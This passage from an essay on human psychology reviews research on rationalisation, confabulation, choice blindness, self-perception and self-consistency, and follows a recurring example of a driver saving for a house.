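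People may also want to be consistent for other reasons, such as to protect their reputation, as Kurzban and Aktipis suggest, or to confirm their existing view of themselves, as William Swann argues. Different motives would produce coherence in different places. If people disliked inconsistency itself, they would remove any contradiction they noticed. If they cared only about its effects on other goals, contradictions would last wherever they didn't affect those goals, as in many voters' opinions about who should own power stations.

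### How far small adjustments could go

Small adjustments could make someone coherent over years only if they reached most of her beliefs and their effects lasted. There is reason to doubt both. In Coppock and Green's experiments, changing one of a person's political opinions did not change related ones. In Holyoak and Simon's study, however, changing one point in a legal case shifted students' views even on unrelated points. This is probably because the students needed every point to reach a single verdict, while most people never have to bring their political opinions together. If so, people are under strong pressure to make their beliefs consistent within a decision, but only weak pressure to keep them consistent from one decision to the next.

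Adjusting one belief at a time can also leave a contradiction in place permanently. Suppose that at the bank the driver thinks her job is secure and she can afford a mortgage, while at home she thinks money is tight and the family can't afford a holiday. The two beliefs in each pair support each other with a weight of 1, and being able to afford a mortgage conflicts with money being tight, with a weight of −0.5. If she accepts all four beliefs, the total is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Rejecting any one of them lowers the total to 0.5 or less, so she has no reason to start, even though rejecting both beliefs in a pair would give the best total, 2.5. This could be one way the fragments Lewis described stay separate.

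The adjustments may not last long either. Simon (2008) found that coherence shifts in people's preferences were short-lived. Changes in political attitudes may last longer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, report lasting changes in people whom they had misled about their own earlier answers.

Even short-lived effects could add up if the same action kept renewing them. Suppose that each payday transfer raises the driver's enthusiasm for a house by 10 points out of 100, and that half of any increase fades before the next payday. After several months, her enthusiasm will be about 20 points above its starting level just after each transfer and about 10 points above it just before the next. If the transfers stop, less than 2 points of the increase will remain four months later. A habit or a standing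 order at the bank could therefore keep both her saving and her wish for a house going for years, but the wish would last because of the saving, not the other way round.

Adjustments of this kind make a person's beliefs and wishes fit whatever she has just done, so they can take her away from a goal as easily as towards it. If the driver spends her refund on a weekend away and then decides that she doesn't much want a house, she is consistent again but no closer to owning one. Someone with a plan would be more likely to keep wanting the house and to save extra the following month.

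## Making sense of one's own behaviour

When the driver spends her refund on a weekend away and then decides that she never much wanted a house, she is rationalising. She credits herself with a preference that would have made the spending reasonable, whether or not that preference influenced her. People can do this fluently even when they have no way of knowing why they acted.

### The shovel and the chicken shed

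Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres, to stop seizures from spreading. What such a patient sees to the left of where he is looking goes to the right hemisphere, and what he sees to the right goes to the left hemisphere, which produces speech in most people.

In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these patients, known as P.S., two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. He then had to pick related pictures from a set. His right hand, which the left hemisphere mainly controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When Gazzaniga asked why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere produced this answer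 without having received the picture of snow, so the answer can't have explained why his left hand actually chose the shovel. Psychologists call a sincere but made-up explanation like this a confabulation.

Later work suggests that these patients are less divided than such cases make them seem. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues described two patients who did well above chance at reporting where an object was and even what it was, with either hand or in words, wherever it appeared. If the operation had left two separate minds, they should have been able to report an object on the left only with the left hand, and one on the right only with the right hand or in words. Yet they couldn't say whether a picture on the left matched one on the right. Some information may travel through smaller connections that the surgeons left intact, or a patient may pick up cues from his own small movements. Patients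 like Pinto's might have been able to say that the shovel went with the snow, but P.S.'s explanation was still wrong because it left the snow out.

### Defending a choice one never made

People with intact brains confabulate too. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman they found more attractive. On some trials they used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why the person had chosen it. Futility Closet's *Choice Blindness* (2021), a blog post on the experiment, puts the detection rate at only 13%. Everyone else explained a choice they hadn't made. In interviews afterwards, 84% said they would have noticed such a switch.

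The same group then set up a stall where shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, said which they preferred, and tried their supposed favourite again before explaining the choice. Hall and colleagues (2010) report in *Magic at the Marketplace* that people noticed no more than a third of the times the samples were secretly switched, and no more than half even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. The second figure probably includes people who mentioned their doubts only later, because Jarrett (2010) says in *What do I want?* that fewer than 20% of those given the wrong one of these two jams realised it at the time. Even after hearing about the trick, fewer than half said they had suspected anything.

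Suppose a man is handed a photograph of a woman he didn't choose and says he chose her for her earrings, when the woman he did choose wasn't wearing any. The earrings can't have been his reason. But this doesn't show that people also invent their reasons when nobody has switched anything. He may have answered an easier question, about what is attractive in the face in front of him, and if the photograph hadn't been switched, that answer might often be right about why he chose her. The choices also mattered very little, and people would notice a switch in a more important choice, such as which house they bought.

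### Bem's outside observer

The psychologist Daryl Bem thought that people work out their own attitudes much as they work out other people's. Someone who hears a student call a dull task enjoyable, and knows he was paid only $1 to say so, will conclude that he liked it. If the student was paid $20, the money is enough to explain what he said, and the listener learns nothing about his opinion. Bem held that the student implicitly makes the same inference about himself, which would explain Festinger and Carlsmith's result without assuming that he felt any discomfort.

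Bem assumed that people can't directly observe the mechanisms behind their behaviour, and that others reward them for explaining it by what they think and want. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that even when people name the real cause of something they did, they have usually inferred it. This seems most plausible when a person has little evidence besides her behaviour. The driver may well learn how much she dislikes a colleague by noticing how often she takes the stairs to avoid him, but she can know that she is hungry without watching herself eat.

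Something must also prompt the inference. In his essay collection *Self to Self* (2020), the philosopher J. David Velleman points out that a person who didn't care why she had done something would never ask what her attitude must have been. He concludes that Bem's theory relies on a motive after all, a wish to understand oneself.

### Whether an invented preference lasts

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested whether people who defended a choice they hadn't made changed their preferences or only their opinion of what they liked. They switched photographs of faces after people had chosen between them, then asked people to choose and rate again. If only their opinion had changed, people should have gone back to preferring their original choice once they saw both faces again. But faces that people had originally rejected, and now believed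 they had chosen, got higher ratings the second time.

This result avoids Chen and Risen's objection to the older experiments on choice, that a choice may only reveal what someone already liked. Here the real choice revealed a liking for the other face, so if that liking were the only influence, the rejected face should have done worse the second time. Johansson and colleagues conclude that choices can affect later preferences.

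Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes an experiment in which Tali Sharot and colleagues tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Although people had made no real choice, they came to like a destination more if they believed they had picked it. Cushman adds that in ordinary choice experiments, people rate an item more highly after choosing it and also choose it more often later. These later choices are harder to explain as a change in what people say about themselves.

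When Strandberg and colleagues misled people about their own political answers, the resulting change in attitudes was still there a week later. The change was larger among those who had also argued for the altered answers, so the invented reasons seem to have added to the effect of the false belief about what they had said. The reasons may have had this effect simply because they were arguments, as when students thought of reasons for higher tuition fees.

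The evidence is mixed on whether people have to remember a choice for it to change their preferences. Salti and colleagues linked the change to memory of the choice, but Cushman cites a 2001 study by Matthew Lieberman and colleagues that found the change even in people who couldn't recall what they had chosen. If that finding is right, some of the effect doesn't depend on any story people tell themselves.

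### What rationalisation could be for

People can come to want something because they have already chosen it. A gambler, for example, may think better of a horse once he has backed it, though he has learned nothing new about it. Cushman argues that this seemingly odd tendency is useful because much of what people do comes from instincts, habits and social norms. These don't work by weighing up beliefs and desires, but natural selection, past rewards and cultural history have shaped them, so they contain information that reasoning lacks. When people rationalise an action, they work out what they would have had to believe and want in order to do it on purpose, and then adopt those beliefs and desires. This makes the information available to reasoning.

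Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes recoils from one by instinct. Beforehand she would have said that there was a 20% chance that such animals are dangerous. She assumes that someone who thought them dangerous would recoil nine times in ten, and someone who thought them harmless one time in ten. Treating her own recoil as a decision, she can work out the chance that snakes are dangerous by Bayes' rule:

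(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18/0.26, or about 69%.

The same rule stops her from concluding that snakes fire crossbows. That would explain the recoil equally well, but she had almost no reason to believe it beforehand.

Suppose a woman recoils from a snake by instinct, then concludes that she did so because she believed it was dangerous. Cushman calls this conclusion a useful fiction. She is wrong about why she moved, since no such belief caused it, but her view of snakes is now more accurate. Cushman disagrees with Bem partly because he thinks the purpose of explaining one's behaviour this way is to build new beliefs and desires, and that accuracy about the old ones hardly matters. Someone who understood natural selection could learn the same thing about snakes without the fiction, by reasoning that people are more likely to have an instinct to avoid an animal if it is dangerous.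 Most people throughout history couldn't have reasoned this way.

Norms can supply information too. In Fiji, pregnant and nursing women avoid certain kinds of seafood because they are taboo. Most of these are toxic and especially risky for babies, though the women don't know this precisely. A mother who explains her own avoidance by supposing that the fish are dangerous can draw conclusions that the taboo doesn't contain, such as that she shouldn't feed them to a sick relative. She could also reach these conclusions by watching other women and assuming that they know something. Cushman suggests that people see too much reason in one another's behaviour partly because learning from that behaviour is useful, whatever produced it.

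Habits are a harder case, because people can also learn by reasoning about the same rewards that train a habit. Cushman answers that people forget the details or never noticed them, and that habits may contain information about which intermediate steps tend to lead to reward. A tennis player who always rushes to the net after serving may explain that she was trying to catch her opponent off balance. If she adopts this as an aim, she can plan how to achieve it.

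Rationalisation could make conduct more coherent by giving people new desires, which, unlike habits, can guide many actions in many settings. Suppose the driver first moved £400 into savings because her bank's app suggested it, and carried on each payday out of habit. When a colleague asks what the money is for, she says it is for a house. If she adopts this explanation, she will also have a reason to save her tax refund, which the payday habit would not have given her.

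The argument holds only if instincts, habits and norms are right more often than not, at least in the cases that people rationalise. A reed warbler that could rationalise feeding the cuckoo in its nest would conclude that the cuckoo was its own chick. Someone who checks his phone whenever he is bored may conclude that he cares about keeping up with the news. Cushman accepts that rationalisation sometimes goes wrong and claims only that it is beneficial on average, but the experiments can't show this. Researchers designed many of them so that the choice carried no information, and nobody has measured the average benefit in ordinary life.

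In a commentary on Cushman's article, Thomas and Sarnecka object that rationalisation sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate. A father who gets up every night for his baby and decides that she is exceptionally charming may be wrong, but take better care of her because he believes it. In reply, Cushman distinguishes rationalisation that transfers information from the more familiar kind, in which people believe what suits them, and says the two have different functions. The distinction is sensible, but it defends his theory only if we can tell which kind a rationalisation is before we know whether it helped.

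### Acting so as to make sense

People rationalise an action after doing it. Velleman argues that their wish to understand themselves also steers them beforehand, towards actions that will make sense to them.

He takes the idea from Prescott Lecky, an American psychologist whose book *Self-Consistency* came out in 1945, four years after his death. Lecky believed that people need to live in a world they can understand, and that each person's view of the world centres on a view of herself. She therefore tries to behave in ways that fit her view of herself. His example is a bright pupil who keeps spelling badly despite years of extra lessons. At some point the pupil accepted that he was a poor speller, and he now misspells words because spelling them correctly, like stealing, would be out of character.

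Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerated, since many other things affect how people spell and whether they steal. But he accepts that people have this motive and sees two ways to satisfy it. A person can work out afterwards why she did something, as Bem described, or she can avoid doing things unless she already knows why she would do them.

Velleman builds an account of intention on the idea that people act to match their own account of what they are doing. Someone pottering around the office at the end of the day says "I'm going home". She wasn't already leaving, and she says it because it will get her to leave. If she then sat down again, her behaviour would no longer match what she had said. Bratman explained why it is useful to settle such questions in advance, and Velleman adds a motive for doing what one has settled on. He also thinks that a reason for an action is whatever makes it intelligible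 to the person doing it. For example, a boy who wants to lie to his parents so that he can go on holiday with his friends will be willing to do so if he can explain the lie in a way that fits how he sees himself. Otherwise, his need to understand himself will hold him back.

Several experiments with children support this. In one from 1975, adults repeatedly told some schoolchildren that they were tidy and others that they ought to be. The first group dropped much less litter, and the improvement lasted. The second improved moderately, then went back to littering as much as children who had been told nothing. Telling children they ought to be tidy may sound like criticism, so a 1980 study by Joan Grusec and Erica Redler compared two kinds of approval. They got children to give some marbles they had won to poor children, then praised some of them for giving and told others that it showed they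 liked helping people. Both remarks led eight-year-olds to give more when they played again, but only the second made them more generous later with coloured pencils. Neither remark affected five- and six-year-olds, who may be too young to think in terms of lasting traits. Both worked equally well on ten-year-olds, who may have concluded for themselves that they liked helping people.

A child who gave away marbles and was told that she likes helping people went on to give away pencils too, which a habit of giving away marbles could not explain. But the description is flattering, and she may simply have wanted to deserve it. Velleman therefore looks for cases where the description isn't flattering. In 1962 Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith gave people false scores on an unfamiliar task. Those told that they had done badly, and then that they had suddenly done well, changed more of their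 answers when they got the chance, as if they preferred to fail consistently. Other researchers have only sometimes replicated this result.

The evidence about anger is better. In an experiment by Dolf Zillmann and colleagues, participants were provoked, exercised vigorously, and then had a chance to retaliate either soon afterwards or after a longer wait. Those who waited longer retaliated more, although their bodies had had more time to calm down. Zillmann's explanation is that people who have just exercised know why their hearts are racing. A little later they are still worked up but no longer attribute it to the exercise, so they think they are angrier than they are and retaliate more.

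The longer wait also gave them more time to brood, which might explain the result. A second experiment makes that less likely, though it measured reported feelings and not retaliation. Researchers showed people erotic material at one of three times after exercise: while they still felt its effects, while the effects continued unnoticed, or after the effects had gone. The middle group reported more arousal than the other two. If time alone had mattered, the last group should have reported at least as much arousal as the middle one.

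The stories people tell about themselves might make their behaviour coherent only for short periods. Velleman himself says that these stories are small and disconnected, about answering a phone or eating a meal, and that people never join them into one. A story of that size would keep someone from wandering off halfway through a call, but it wouldn't keep her saving for five years. For that she would need a more lasting picture of herself, like the one the children got from being told they were tidy.

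### A goal read into the past

In the informal essay *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen hypothesises that a person looks back at what she has done, asks what a coherent agent who behaved like that would have been trying to achieve, and adopts the answer as a goal. She then pursues it more deliberately than before. Her new behaviour becomes part of what she interprets next time, so a few inborn tendencies could eventually grow into a set of values.

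Making sense of their own behaviour might be how people come to have goals that natural selection could not have built in directly. A newborn has no concept of death, but children avoid pain, cold, hunger and being alone. Someone who notices what these have in common might conclude that she has been trying to stay alive, and start to fear death itself.

Benson-Tilsen calls the idea ambiguous and raises several of the objections himself. Infants pay special attention to snakes, and many adults fear them. Perhaps people interpret their early interest as a sign that snakes are dangerous, but they could also interpret it as a sign that snakes are good to eat. Infants are just as interested in faces, yet few people grow up thinking faces are a threat. Unless something determines which interpretation a person chooses, the hypothesis could explain almost anything.

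The driver could also interpret her own record in several ways. She has saved £400 a month for two years, reads property listings and rarely buys clothes. She could conclude that she wants a house, that she wants to be secure, or that she is frugal. All three fit the record equally well, but they would lead her to act differently if she inherited a house. In the first case she could stop saving, in the second she might save for her old age, and in the third she would probably go on saving without any particular purpose.

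An observer who invents a goal to fit someone's behaviour has explained nothing. But if the person invents the goal herself and adopts it, it affects what she does next, even if it had no part in what she did before. Others can check for this effect. Benson-Tilsen proposes such a check to rule out the possibility that people only pretend to hold a value to impress others. If they have really adopted it, they should still act on it when nobody is watching.

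Past behaviour doesn't always affect later behaviour in the same way, however. Someone who has put up a small sign for a cause is more likely to agree later to a big, ugly one in the front garden. But in other studies, people who have done something good seem to feel entitled to do something bad, an effect called moral licensing. After a month of careful saving, the driver might conclude that she is a saver, or that she has earned a weekend in Paris. The hypothesis would be much more informative if it predicted which conclusion she would draw.

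### A consistent life can be a bad one

If people mainly want to make sense to themselves, an unhappy or wicked life could suit them as well as a good one. Velleman accepts that trying to make sense to oneself can lead to immoral behaviour. In an experiment he describes, people did a clerical task and then saw descriptions of it that made it sound either helpful or self-serving. Those who had been thinking of it as little more than making marks on paper were readier to accept whichever description they saw, and they preferred future studies described in similar terms. The process itself did not favour helping others over getting ahead. A swindler who sees himself as a swindler also seems, at first sight, to understand himself perfectly well. Velleman says that a theory like his still needs to explain why it is more rational to think of oneself as honest than as dishonest, and he has tried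 to do so elsewhere.

William Swann's work on self-verification shows how the process can harm the person. In *The Saboteur Within*, Ashokkumar and Swann report that people with a low opinion of themselves tend to choose the company of someone who has judged them unfavourably over someone who has praised them. They may say they like the praise but the critic seems to know them better. If they have to choose quickly, or while rehearsing a phone number, they choose the person who praised them. Married people with negative views of themselves are less committed to a spouse who thinks well of them. People who are still dating prefer to be admired, whatever they think of themselves.

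Ashokkumar and Swann think a stable view of oneself is worth having because it makes social life predictable, but it can also lead people to stay with partners who belittle them or employers who exploit them. Velleman points out that these findings concern which opinions people seek out and believe. They don't show that someone who thinks he is a bad speller will misspell words to match his view of himself, so Lecky's claim about the pupil remains unproven.

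Seeking out critics isn't fully coherent either. Someone who likes praise and wants to be loved, but withdraws from the person who loves her, is acting consistently with her opinion of herself but against her own wishes. By Shea's standard she is undermining herself, as the diner did at the buffet. Acting in ways that make sense to oneself brings behaviour into line with one's self-image, but it makes behaviour coherent overall only if that self-image fits what one wants.

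### What the story leaves out

A self-image can also guide behaviour only if the person notices the behaviour and connects it with that image. Suppose the driver thinks of herself as careful with money. She moves her £400 into savings on payday, and it would feel strange not to. She also spends £15 on coffee and lunch every working day, or £315 in a month with 21 working days, but this doesn't trouble her because she has never thought of it as a decision about money. Mazar and Wood's participants likewise overlooked habit when they explained why they drank coffee.

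A person's memory of her choices may also be wrong. The people who defended the wrong photographs were being consistent with choices they had never made. So a person's account of her life could be coherent even if her conduct was not, and we can't use the account as evidence about her conduct without checking it against an independent record.

The comparison would also help show whether the story affects what she does. If a friend goes through the driver's bank statements with her and adds up the lunches, Velleman's theory implies that she should feel some pressure either to spend less on them or to stop thinking of herself as careful. She might also decide that good food is a sensible investment, which would let her keep the story without spending less. If she does none of these things and keeps spending £15 a day and calling herself careful, her self-image probably has little influence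 on her spending.
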